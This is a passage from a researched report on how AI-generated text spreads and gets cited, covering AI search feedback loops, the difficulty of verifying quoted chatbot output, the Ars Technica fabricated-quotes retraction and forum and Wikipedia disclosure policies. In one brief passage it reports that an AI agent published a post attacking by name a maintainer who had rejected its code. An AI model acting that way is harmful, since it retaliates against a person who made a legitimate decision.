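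Grok started from Wikipedia's text, so an answer that cites both encyclopedias for the same fact may have only one source. Law also compared the wording of 10,000 pairs of articles on the same subjects and found them much more alike in meaning than mismatched pairs.

Grokipedia's record of its own changes is also unreliable. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) compared archived copies of about 480 entries from before and after 24 April 2026 and found that none of the text had changed. In August, the entry on SpaceX still didn't mention that the company had gone public in June. A chatbot citing the entry would have passed on old information from a site that seemed current. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September.

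The log of suggested edits contained errors even before the freeze. After an apparent mass rewrite on 14 March, the system relabelled many accepted edits as rejected, although in several cases the articles still contained the changes. Someone using the log to date a claim, as Wikipedia's edit history was used to date the toaster hoax, could wrongly conclude that an edit was never made.

### When an answer becomes a source

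An AI search engine can also end up citing its own earlier answer. Someone asks the engine a question, has an LLM turn the answer into an article, and posts it without the answer's links. The engine indexes the article and cites it when someone else asks the same question. That person sees what looks like an independent source, although its content came from the engine. This can happen without anyone involved knowing it, and no human has to write the articles that repeat the claim, as newspaper writers did in the circular sourcing around the toaster.

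AI search engines already cite pages from Factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool". Pangram classified all 28 of the site's pages cited in the audit as AI-written. On political questions, Copilot cited Factually.co more than any other AI-written source.

Druck and Smith simulated what happens when an AI search engine's answers become its sources. They gave a model a question and the pages that a commercial engine had cited for it, and collected ten answers. They had the model expand one answer into an article, replaced one of the original pages with it, and asked again. In one run, they asked who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are. At the start, all ten answers named Kai Cenat, and only two named Squeezie. After five rounds, every streamer appeared either in all the answers or in none. Ninja, whom many of the first answers had mentioned, no longer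 appeared, and xQc had gone from half the answers to all of them.

Across 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 79.6% ended with essentially identical answers. A single article was often enough to cause this. With OpenAI's model, 3% of the "best of" questions had identical lists at the start, and 22.8% did after the model's own article replaced one of the original pages. Replacing all the pages at once raised the share only to 28.7%. The models cited their own articles disproportionately often, even after controlling for quality. When Druck and Smith added no such articles, the answers stayed varied.

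The feedback loop in the simulations is more closed than the one on the web. Each model read articles it had written itself, and no people published new pages in the meantime. This was also true of the most realistic version, in which the articles had to compete with the original pages in a search and about three-quarters of the questions still collapsed.

Druck and Smith left out questions with one correct answer, so they didn't test whether errors spread in this way. To see how such errors could start, suppose a model gets a date wrong in one answer out of ten, and ten people each publish the answer it gives them. The chance that at least one of the ten articles contains the wrong date is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If a search engine retrieves one with the wrong date, it can cite the article for an error that most users would never have seen.

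## Why is quoted AI output hard to verify?

Some people who post a chatbot's answer do mention the chatbot. A forum reply might read "I asked ChatGPT, and your lease is void", followed by a quoted paragraph. Readers may doubt both that ChatGPT wrote the paragraph and that the lease is void. A lawyer can settle whether the lease is void by reading it, regardless of who or what wrote the paragraph. Proving that ChatGPT wrote the paragraph requires evidence about the conversation, and that evidence would not establish whether the lease is void.

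A quotation can accurately reproduce AI output that is false. For example, ChatGPT gave two contradictory answers about the invented disease bixonimania, and only one was right. A made-up quotation can also happen to state something true.

### Repeating the prompt

The obvious test of a quotation is to give the same model the same prompt. The test usually fails even when the quotation is genuine, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. The probability of each possible next token depends on a score *s* that the model computes for it:

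probability of token i = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σ exp(sⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature, nearly all the probability goes to the tokens with the highest scores. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the highest-scoring token.

The chance of getting a whole passage again is the product of the chances of its tokens. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens, or about 75 English words, and each had on average a 90% chance of coming up. The average here is the geometric mean, the number that gives the same product when multiplied by itself 100 times. The chance of repeating the passage is then

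0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027

or about 3 in 100,000. Someone would have to run the prompt about 26,000 times for an even chance of seeing the passage again. Not every token has to be uncertain for this to happen. Ninety tokens that were certain and ten with a 35% chance each give almost the same result. Length matters too. If the average were 99%, a passage of 100 tokens would reappear 37% of the time, but one of 500 tokens would reappear less than 1% of the time.

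A failed rerun is therefore very weak evidence of forgery. In the 90% example, a rerun would fail to reproduce a genuine quotation 99,997 times in 100,000, and would practically always fail to reproduce an invented one.

In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) ran each prompt 20 or 30 times on two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly 99% of the answers were distinct. On average, two answers to the same prompt shared only about half of their vocabulary.

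The substance of an answer can vary less than its wording. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), researchers asked GPT-5 three times to write test cases for the same 43 software requirements. About 96% of the test cases were valid in each run, and for 33 of the requirements the number of valid cases never changed, though the cases themselves could differ. Rerunning a prompt several times may therefore show whether the model tends to give a certain answer, even if it doesn't reproduce the quoted words.

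A quotation can be genuine and still misrepresent the model. If a model gives a certain answer one time in twenty, a user who generates twenty responses has a 64% chance of seeing that answer at least once, and can post only that response.

### Fixed settings and open models

Programmers who use a model through a developer interface can often set the temperature to 0, which should make the output repeatable. GPT-5 doesn't let users change the temperature, and for other models the setting helps less than one would expect.

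For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab gave Alibaba's openly published model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

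The same prompt can produce different text because computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens have nearly the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and all the text after that point may change. The output can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service, which nobody can recreate later.

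Nicholson also found that answers varied at temperature 0. The number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama. Nicholson treats these figures as the chance that a repeat gives a new answer, but they slightly overstate it, because a model that always gave the same answer would still score 0.03 to 0.05 (one distinct answer in 20 or 30 runs). Replacing a few words in the prompt with synonyms raised the figures to 0.57 and 0.27, so a rerun is even less likely to match when a person reports only the gist of a prompt.

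Engineers can remove the rounding differences. When Thinking Machines Lab changed the software so that it always added numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The change slowed a speed test on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes open software that also makes answers repeatable at higher temperatures. The software lets users fix the seed, the number from which it generates its random choices, and runs about 34% slower on average.

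Reproducing an answer also requires the same hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics chips can change the answers. The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, because an early difference can change the steps that follow. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this numerical noise affects tokens most when their probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all when it is close to 0 or 1.

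With an openly published model, a checker doesn't need to regenerate the text. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a test that works even when the checker's hardware differs from the original. Many systems sample by adding a random number *g* to each token's score and taking the highest total:

chosen token = the token with the largest sᵢ + T × gᵢ

The seed determines every *g*. The checker runs the prompt and the finished text through the model in one pass and works out which token the model would have chosen at each position, given the preceding text. Because each prediction starts from the actual text, a rounding difference at one position doesn't throw off the rest. With the right settings, over 98% of the tokens matched exactly. Where a token doesn't match, the gap between its total and that of the token the model would have chosen shows how far off it is. With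 300 tokens, the test could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly used a compressed version of the model.

If a person publishes the prompt, the seed, the settings and the exact name of an open model, others can check whether the quoted text came from it, but few quotations include all of these. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish the weights of the models that people usually quote, and the chat windows don't show a seed. Even a match is limited evidence, because someone who wants a particular passage can try one seed after another until the model writes it. In the example with a chance of 3 in 100,000, this would take about 38,000 attempts on average, which a computer can do unattended.

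None of this affects whether the text is true. If the model had been wrong about Feynman's birthplace, the repaired software would have produced the same wrong birthplace 1,000 times.

### What the rerun can't recreate

Even with perfect software, reproducing a quoted output requires the same model and the same input. Companies update the systems behind their chatbots without announcing every change, and they withdraw old models. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) therefore advises researchers to report the model version, settings and date, and to archive the raw output instead of relying on a later rerun.

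Temporary bugs also make quoted output hard to verify. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English prompts. If a user had accurately quoted such an answer, anyone who tried to reproduce it after the bug was fixed would have failed.

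A chatbot's input includes more than the user's question. The company adds instructions that the user normally doesn't see. Many chatbots also let users save standing instructions, and some carry details from earlier conversations into later ones. Two people who type the same question may therefore give the model different inputs without knowing it.

A model's reply also depends on earlier messages in the same chat. A user can tell the model to play an angry landlord, ask it a legal question, and quote only the answer. The model wrote those words, but a reader who hasn't seen the first message will misunderstand them.

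If the chatbot searches the web, its answer also depends on what the search finds that day. According to a library guide from Fox Valley Technical College, repeating a search tends to produce a similar Google AI Overview, but sometimes with new references. News coverage can change the results much more. It did so for bixonimania, so nobody can recover the chatbots' 2024 answers about it by asking again.

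Screenshots, which people often offer as proof, are easy to fake. Anyone can change the words on a page with a web browser's built-in developer tools, and a screenshot of the altered page looks the same as a real one. A pasted transcript is even easier to edit.

A shared link to a chat is better evidence than a pasted quotation, because the chatbot's provider hosts the page and the user can't simply retype the answer. But the link stops working if the user deletes the chat or the provider removes the page. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Generative AI* also warns that people who receive a link can continue the chat. If they quote from their own continuation and cite the original link, other readers won't find the words there. A shared page may also leave out the standing instructions and stored memories that shaped the answer. A transcript with the provider's cryptographic signature would let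 readers detect edits, but it wouldn't solve all of these other problems.

### A model's words in a person's mouth

A writer can also make the opposite mistake and present a model's wording as something a person said. The technology site Ars Technica did this on 13 February 2026 in an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun, which he identified as an AI agent. A post attacking him by name then appeared on the account's website, and he described the episode on his own blog.

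The Ars Technica article by Benj Edwards and Kyle Orland cited Shambaugh's blog but quoted sentences that weren't on it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives one example, in which Shambaugh supposedly predicted that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace".

Shambaugh noticed the sentences because he knew he hadn't written them. Ars Technica had not contacted him before publishing. Readers, including regulars on the site's forum, also saw that the quotations were missing from the linked blog, according to Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*.

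The site removed the article the same day. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) dates the removal two days later, but a staff member announced it on Friday afternoon in a forum message that a commenter copied to Shambaugh's blog. In Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), dated 15 February, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher retracted the article and wrote that an AI tool had generated the quotations and that a review of recent work had found no other cases.

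Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, guessed that a chatbot had invented the sentences because his blog blocks AI software from reading it. Edwards gave a different explanation in a statement that Aftermath reprints. He said he was ill with COVID and adding material from a new Shambaugh post to the previous day's draft. He tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, meant to extract quotations word for word. The tool refused to process the post, which described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with a paraphrase, which went into his notes as if it were a quotation. He didn't check the notes against the blog before using them.

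If Edwards's account is right, ChatGPT had access to the real text, and the error came from confusion over which words were whose. His account relies on memory, because his statement describes the exchange without reproducing it. Edwards wrote that Orland had no part in the mistake. TheWrap reports that Ars Technica later fired Edwards.

A detector would probably not have caught the AI-generated quotations. If, as Edwards maintains, people wrote the rest of the article, the AI text was only a few sentences long, and detectors do badly on short passages. Readers could check the quotations in seconds by searching the linked post for the quoted words, but only because the article attributed them to a public page. If the writers had attributed them to a phone call, readers would have had nothing to search, and only Shambaugh could have exposed them.

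Shambaugh could credibly deny the words, but nobody can do the same for a chatbot. If a reader asks ChatGPT whether it wrote a certain paragraph for somebody else last March, it will write a plausible reply without having any record of that conversation.

### What citation styles ask for

Three citation styles widely used by university students and academics now have rules for citing chatbots: those of the American Psychological Association (APA), the Modern Language Association (MLA) and *The Chicago Manual of Style*.

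In April 2023, according to a guide by James Cook University's library, APA told writers to cite the chatbot software rather than its output, because it considered the output impossible for readers to retrieve. It also ruled out treating the output as a personal communication, because no person had communicated it. Shared links have since made chats retrievable, and APA's guidance of September 2025 lets writers cite a particular chat. Oklahoma State University's *AI in Academic Research and Writing* summarises the format as the company, date, chat title, description, tool or model, and web address. Writers can still cite only the tool, for example if publishing the chat would be unethical.

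MLA's rules, revised in August 2025 and quoted in St. Charles Community College's *Citation Guides*, say that writers shouldn't treat an AI tool as an author, should name the model as exactly as they can, and should give a stable link to the conversation if the tool offers one. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Citation, Documentation of Sources* is less strict. Naming the tool in the text is enough for most writing, but a formal note should include the date and the link from the "Share" button. Writers should also say if they edited the output for style or content.

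| | APA | MLA | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the author's place | The company, such as OpenAI | Nobody; the entry starts with a description of the output or prompt | Nobody in a note; the company in a bibliography |
| Where the prompt goes | In the text or an appendix | In the entry or the text | In the text or the note |
| If no public link exists | Cite the tool | Give the tool's general address | Normally leave it out of the bibliography |

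These rules preserve much of what people lose when they paste an answer, but the standard entries don't include standing instructions, memory or temperature. A full transcript can provide some of the missing context. Trinity University's *Citing AI All Styles* (2025) notes that writers may add one in an appendix if readers need to see the whole exchange. Readers then have to trust that the writer copied it correctly, as they do with interview notes.

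### Should a chatbot be cited for facts?

A correct citation of AI output may still mislead readers about who made a claim. Nogueira and Rein, in *Chatbots*, argue that scholars should disclose their use of chatbots but never cite them as sources. If a text quotes Charles Darwin and cites a page in one of his books, readers know who made the claim and where to find it. A citation to "OpenAI" suggests that the company made the claim, although nobody there may ever have seen it. When scholars cite an organisation such as the United Nations, people there have decided what goes into the report and answer for it.

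Nogueira and Rein also object that readers can't reproduce a chatbot's answer or trace it to its sources. They add that a rule allowing copying with a citation may encourage students to paste in text they haven't thought about, and that publishers couldn't enforce it because they can't reliably tell who has used a chatbot.

Some of these objections are out of date. A shared link lets readers see the answer without reproducing it, and the best detectors are much more reliable on long passages than the ones Nogueira and Rein had in mind. The objection about tracing remains, because even a perfect record of what the model wrote may not show where a claim came from.

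For facts, MLA advises writers to open the pages that a chatbot cites, read them and cite those, according to a guide from the University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez. MLA treats Google's AI Overviews as search results, which writers use to find sources but don't cite in their place.

A chat can still be cited for a narrower purpose, as a primary source for what the model wrote. When *Nature* reported that chatbots had described bixonimania as real, their answers were the subject of the story, so a quotation with the tool's name and the date was the right evidence. It would be poor evidence for a claim about eyelid disease.

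### Is a model's text testimony?

When people can't check a statement themselves, they often accept it because of who made it, which philosophers call relying on testimony. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026), a master's thesis in philosophy, illustrates the main dispute about testimony with the example of a closed road. If an honest, well-informed friend tells you that the main road is closed, you have good reason to believe it. If a new neighbour you know nothing about tells you the same, some philosophers think you may believe it unless you have a reason not to, while others think you first need evidence that the neighbour is reliable. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, whom DuVall discusses, holds that a hearer should assess whether the speaker is sincere and competent on the matter.

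Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), published on the forum LessWrong under the name TsviBT, is about posts written with AI. Benson-Tilsen argues that even when two people publish identical texts, the thinking behind each one matters, because people react to a text according to how it came about. Someone who makes a claim in public implies that they believe it for good reasons, that it is worth saying now, and that they will answer questions about it. They stake some reputation on it, and others remember whether they turned out to be right.

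According to Benson-Tilsen, no mind behind LLM-written text keeps investigating the subject or corrects itself later, and readers have no one to question. Benson-Tilsen therefore argues that people should not share such text as though a person had written it.

Questioning people also shows whether they are independent witnesses. In Benson-Tilsen's example, David hears bad things about Alice from Carol and Bob, and he can find out by asking them that they both rely on Eve. Strangers who post text from the same model often can't say where the model got the claim.

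Benson-Tilsen also describes a dilemma for anyone about to post such text. If it contains something surprising that the poster hasn't investigated, they don't know enough to publish it. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, there is little reason to post it.

One reply is that readers may care only about the content. A commenter on the essay compares two imaginary posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that anyone can verify is a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers. The other collects Vietnam veterans' first-hand accounts of human rights abuses. If an LLM had written both, the number would be just as valuable, but the accounts would be worthless.

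The reply works for the number because the number is easy to check. Benson-Tilsen argues that most of what people tell each other is hard to check, and much of the web falls between the two examples. The tenant in the forum can't easily tell whether the paragraph about the lease is right, so how it was written is part of the tenant's evidence, just as it matters whether a friend or a stranger reported the closed road.

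An LLM's output can be good evidence without being testimony. DuVall concludes that under the right conditions an LLM can count as a credible expert, but not as a credible ordinary testifier whose word alone justifies a belief. A user who has tested a model on a hundred questions about leases has a reason to trust its next answer about them, as they would trust a reliable instrument. A forum reader who doesn't know which model a poster used or what the poster asked it doesn't have that reason.

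A person can also vouch for the text. If somebody writes that an LLM summarised a report and that they checked every figure against the original, they have given testimony about the summary. Another commenter on the essay compares this to publishing a ghostwriter's work, where the named author is responsible for the words. The second part of Benson-Tilsen's dilemma is weak here, because a person can be good at checking figures and bad at writing.

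The value of vouching for a text depends on what the person did to check it. Edwards put his name to quotations he hadn't compared with the blog. But because a named person was responsible, readers got an explanation, a correction and an apology within days. An anonymous page with the same quotations might still be online.

Commenters objected most to the essay's claim that there is no mind behind the text. One pointed out that reasoning models write out their work and correct it during a task. Benson-Tilsen answered that these models lack the deeper thinking that creates new concepts. The advice about posting doesn't depend on who is right because, as another commenter observed, even if LLMs had minds, their text still wouldn't be the testimony of the person who posted it.

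Most real cases mix human and AI writing, and Benson-Tilsen accepts that the objection weakens as a person changes more of the text. For one post that LessWrong's moderators had featured, a member called Buck wrote a draft, had Claude Opus 4.1 write a version, and then heavily edited that version. The post included statements such as "When I was a teenager, I spent a bunch of time unsupervised online". If the model had made up that memory, editing the rest of the post would not have made it true.

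Benson-Tilsen's advice to people who post AI text, "Just give me the prompt", doesn't work well for such mixtures. A long conversation has no single prompt, and rerunning all of its prompts would produce a different text. Buck instead published the original draft, which contained word for word the two personal statements that a commenter had questioned, so the model had not invented them.

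## What disclosure rules have communities adopted?

In March 2026, LessWrong's moderators cited Benson-Tilsen's essay on testimony, published on the forum not long before, as a strong influence on their new policy for AI text, the second in a year. Other forums, Wikipedia and several software projects have written rules too. The rules differ mainly in how much AI involvement makes a text count as AI text, who has to vouch for it, where the label goes, and how moderators enforce them.

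### Two policies on one forum

LessWrong's first policy, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (24 March 2025), barred first-time writers from using any AI text in their submissions. Established members could use a model as a writing or research assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. They had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, the moderators asked for at least one minute of work per 50 words.

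Under the guideline, a 1,000-word post would need 20 minutes of work, four or five times as long as it takes to read. The moderators wanted authors to read the text several times and edit it significantly. Twenty minutes may be enough for that, but it isn't much time for checking facts. An author who spent all of it on ten cited sources would have two minutes for each. Only the author knows how long the work took, so the moderators had no way to enforce the guideline.

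Members could post unedited AI text in two ways. They could put it, for example a transcript of a research chat, in a labelled section that stayed folded until a reader clicked on it, if the post made sense without it. They could also quote a model when its output was the subject of the post, if they named the model and described how they had prompted it.

The moderators also wrote rules for AI agents, which remain in force. An agent may write a post with a person who puts real work into it and vouches for the result. It may post alone only if it has information few people know and has thought through its belief that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future.

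A year later, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* changed the rules for people. The moderators conceded that the condition about style had amounted to a ban on LLM text, which they had enforced mostly consistently on newcomers and "very inconsistently" on existing members. They now define "LLM output" as text that an LLM wrote, even if a person edited it, or text that a person wrote and an LLM substantially edited. The definition excludes a person's text that an LLM only lightly edited, computer code, and a person's own wording of facts and arguments found with an LLM's help.

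LLM output must go into a special block whose header names the model that wrote it. (The announcement contained an example written by Claude Opus 4.6.) Software scans the rest of the post with a detector and rejects the post if its score is above a threshold. The moderators had already screened newcomers' posts this way. They extended the screening to established members and lowered the threshold.

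The policy is based on the testimony argument and doesn't rely on the disputed claim that an LLM has no mind. It also covers heavy AI editing, because a model adds qualifiers and swaps words in ways that change the meaning, and authors easily overlook these changes.

### How much AI makes a text AI text?

The AI researcher Neel Nanda objected in the comments that one label covered very different amounts of human work. He often dictates a complete rough draft, gives Google's Gemini the recording and samples of his earlier writing, asks it to preserve his voice, and edits the result. As he read the policy, he would have had to label several of his popular posts as LLM content. He expected readers to take the block as a sign of "LLM slop which you should ignore", and proposed a tag with several levels of AI involvement.

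A moderator replied that a post marked as half AI-written would defeat the purpose. LessWrong posts often contain statements such as "I was surprised by X", and if a model made up some of these, a percentage label doesn't fix them. Nanda then suggested that authors declare they stand by the content as if they had written it themselves. The moderator didn't trust people to judge this correctly, because many newcomers already put such declarations on largely AI-generated posts, and experienced members were making the same mistake, though less often.

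Nanda's own posts were acceptable. The moderators distinguish using a model to clean up dictation from using it to write, and all four posts he had linked scored 0.0 on their detector. Oliver Habryka, one of the moderators, explained that a model may suggest changes to a few individual sentences but may not rewrite several in a row or add paragraphs. Nanda pointed out that he couldn't have known this from the policy.

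His case exposed a mismatch in the policy. The policy defines LLM output by how an author worked, which moderators cannot see, and a footnote to the word "substantially" in the definition reads "We'll know it when we see it." The scan and the moderators' own impressions depend instead on how the text reads. Two authors who work the same way can therefore get different results if one's prose looks more like a model's.

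Other members argued that good mixed writing seldom falls into separate human and AI passages. One proposed different labels for unedited, transcribed, heavily AI-edited, AI-drafted and mixed text. The moderators agreed that the single block was crude but worried that more categories would confuse authors and readers. In *A letter to the Editor*, a newcomer named Richard accepted that the moderators should remove blatantly AI-generated posts, but wanted "quality control, not a purity test" for posts with something worthwhile in them.

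Some communities ban nearly all AI-generated text, which avoids having to decide how much AI use is acceptable. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, forbids both pasting a chatbot's answer and using a chatbot to "reword" one's own, according to its *Policy* (2026). The news and discussion site Hacker News bans both generated and AI-edited comments, with no exception for people writing in a second language.

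Wikipedia's editors restricted AI-generated text in steps. On 24 November 2025, the English edition adopted a guideline against using LLMs to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 20 March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, editors accepted a ban on using LLMs to generate or rewrite articles or to add text to existing ones. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support for the ban in a discussion among more than 40 editors.

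Wikipedia's editors made exceptions for translation and for AI suggestions on an editor's own writing, then narrowed the second within days. On 22 March, the guideline on writing articles with large language models allowed suggested "refinements". By 27 March, when Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted it, editors could accept only "basic copyedits". According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, these are corrections to things like spelling and punctuation, with at most small fixes such as splitting a sentence that is too long.

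The editors' reason is that an LLM asked to polish a sentence can change its meaning so that the cited source no longer supports it, much as the microplastics claim changed while its citation stayed the same.

In July 2026, the developers of GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell, were discussing a draft policy on LLMs. Moritz Angermann asked on their mailing list where attribution should start, and whether he would have to credit his text editor or an LLM that completed a single name in his code. Wolfgang (2026) answered that the rule covered only LLMs, because users can understand how an editor works but not how an LLM behaves. This answer doesn't address code copied from Stack Overflow answers, which Angermann had also listed. Someone tracing a mistake in the code would need to know about a copied answer more than about a completed name.

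Angermann also wanted contributors who speak English as a second language to be allowed to improve their documentation with an LLM. Wolfgang replied that they might then never learn to write better themselves. They disagreed, too, about the draft's claim that LLM code often looks much like human code but contains different mistakes. Angermann wanted a source for it. Wolfgang thought good judgement based on experience could be worth more than a citation. He may be right about how to run a compiler project, but a reader who doubts the claim cannot check his experience.

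### Who vouches for the content?

In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, suggested a rule for LessWrong that doesn't depend on labels. People could post samples of a model's output as samples, but anyone posting AI text for another purpose would have to improve it first. They would also have to check that the references exist and support what the text attributes to them, that the text makes sense, and that any AI edits are improvements. LessWrong's 2025 policy took a similar approach.

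Gwern argues that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. Readers give a comment their time because they assume its author tried to make it worth reading, and those who want ChatGPT's opinion can ask ChatGPT. Gwern would treat AI text that the poster hasn't improved as spam, downvoting it and banning the people who post it.

Stop Citing AI's *But ChatGPT Said…* is a single page to send to somebody who has pasted a chatbot's answer as proof. It compares an LLM to a person who has read thousands of books but doesn't remember where they read what. The comparison is fair for a model answering from training, but less so for one that has searched the web and linked to its sources. The page goes too far in calling an answer just "a common combination of words", because an answer can be both common and correct. But it only advises against presenting the answer as authoritative,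 and that advice holds whether or not the model searched the web.

Stop Sloppypasta uses "sloppypasta" for LLM output that somebody pastes to other people "unread, unrefined, and unrequested". In one example, a colleague asks why fewer people have opened the company's emails since it changed the format of the subject lines. Another colleague pastes a long list of possible causes from ChatGPT that mentions neither the change nor the company. In a second, someone presents a chatbot's report on competitors as their own research. Their colleagues have no reason to check it, and if it is wrong, the sender's reputation suffers.

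According to the site, writing used to take at least as much effort as reading, so a long message showed that somebody had thought about it. With an LLM, writing takes almost no effort, and the work of checking falls to the recipients. If a pasted answer contains ten claims that each take three minutes to check, the sender could check them all in half an hour. If 40 people receive the answer and each checks it alone, they spend 20 hours. Most of them probably won't check it, and some will assume that the sender did.

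The site supports its history with bloggers' remarks rather than measurements, and the balance it describes was never perfect. Long before chatbots existed, people forwarded articles and scholars cited papers that they hadn't read. LLMs extend the problem to new text that nobody has read.

According to Wikipedia's information page, whoever adds or restores LLM text in an article has to show that it complies with the rules. An editor who is certain or nearly certain that text came from an LLM can act without first identifying a false statement in it. The page illustrates the danger with Gemini's reply to a prompt about the "greater-toothed pademelon", an animal that doesn't exist. The reply said that the animal lived in wildlife preserves in Queensland and described its habits, using details that belong to a real species of pademelon.

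The Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in May 2026. InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reports that the person who adds or edits material is ultimately responsible for it. Editors may translate with AI only if they know both languages and check the result carefully.

Software projects can ask for more, because contributors have to discuss their work with reviewers. The *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* of web-platform-tests, a shared collection of tests for web browsers, allows LLM-written code, but one person must submit each proposed change, write its description, understand every part of it and be ready to answer technical questions. The project records the code under the name of the person who takes responsibility for it, whatever role an LLM played.

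Some people see no need for rules specific to AI. In *Posting results from generative "AI" (LLM) queries*, a message to the mailing list of OpenStack, a set of open-source cloud software, Jeremy Stanley complained of enthusiastic answers that people seemed to have pasted from a chatbot and passed off as their own experience. Some were about a different project with the same name. He didn't want an AI policy, but asked everyone to make clear when they had consulted another source, and which one. A draft rule in *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a discussion on the Python programming language's forum, similarly required people to attribute any text they hadn't written and check its basic accuracy. The rule would have covered both AI text and ordinary plagiarism, but some members wanted no LLM text at all, and others urged the rule's author to wait.

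### Where the label goes

LessWrong's blocks for AI-written text use a sans-serif typeface, while the rest of a post uses a serif one. Many readers missed the difference. One thought that only the paragraph with the model's name was AI-written. Another almost complained that the announcement broke its own rule, before realising that the text was in a block.

Habryka had made the blocks subtle on purpose, to let curious readers find out who wrote a passage without constantly reminding everyone. He argued that a conspicuous box would discourage authors from labelling their text and from using AI at all. Another moderator preferred the look of a block quotation, which would mark LLM text as quoted and separate from the post's main text. Gwern added that the team behind Gwern.net had tried the same two kinds of typeface to mark editors' insertions, but even Gwern often failed to notice them,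 so the team switched to a typewriter-style font.

For anyone tracing a claim, the most serious fault is that the formatting marking the blocks can be lost. One member who reads LessWrong through a feed reader, a program that collects new posts from many sites, commented that the program ignored the formatting, so the blocks looked like the rest of the post. The member asked the moderators to put the label in ordinary text. Copying a passage into a plain-text message also removes the formatting.

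The moderators of the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a site for people trying to do good as effectively as possible, first asked authors to disclose AI writing at the top of each post. Some readers objected. One argued that an essay's first line should draw readers in or carry its main point, and that the rule was scaring people into disclosing even copy-editing. A moderator replied that the note was there to help readers, who might already have wasted their time if they found it only at the end.

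A commenter called Nick compared the note to the list of ingredients on a packet of food. Another replied that we need the list because we can't see what is in food, whereas anyone can judge a text by reading it. The comparison is better than this reply suggests, because readers can't see which claims the author looked up.

Software projects often put the label in the project's history. The web-platform-tests project encourages, but does not require, contributors who rely heavily on an LLM to describe how they used it in the commit message, the note saved with each change to the code. In discussions, contributors must label LLM text and collapse it, or format it as a quotation if it is no longer than a paragraph. According to Wikipedia's information page, editors should similarly mention LLM use in the edit summary, a short note in the article's history. Few readers open the history, but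 the note stays there after the text changes.

### How moderators enforce the rules

Relying on authors to disclose AI use didn't work well on the EA Forum. According to *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026), people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added unnecessary notes, while some low-effort AI posts opened with a statement that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text. A careful reader would have given those posts more credit than they deserved.

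On 3 July 2026, the moderators dropped the requirement and let software label the posts. The software runs each post through Pangram and marks it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves it unmarked. The moderators chose broad bands to avoid depending on Pangram's exact scores, and they set the limits so that some posts with a little AI text go unmarked. Authors can see their label while drafting and dispute it with the moderators. Comments get no automatic label.

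The moderators called Pangram "remarkably accurate" on the forum's posts, but they had little to check its scores against, because they had been using those scores to decide which posts needed a disclosure and authors' statements were unreliable. The detector's measured error rates, covered earlier, are better evidence. Errors do less harm on the EA Forum, where a wrongly flagged author gets a label they can dispute, than on LessWrong, where the software rejects the post.

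When a LessWrong member asked how to quote someone else's unlabeled text that was probably AI-written, a moderator advised putting it in a block so that the site's AI detector wouldn't reject the post. The moderator suggested a header such as the author's name followed by "suspected LLM usage", which means a header can contain a guess by the person quoting.

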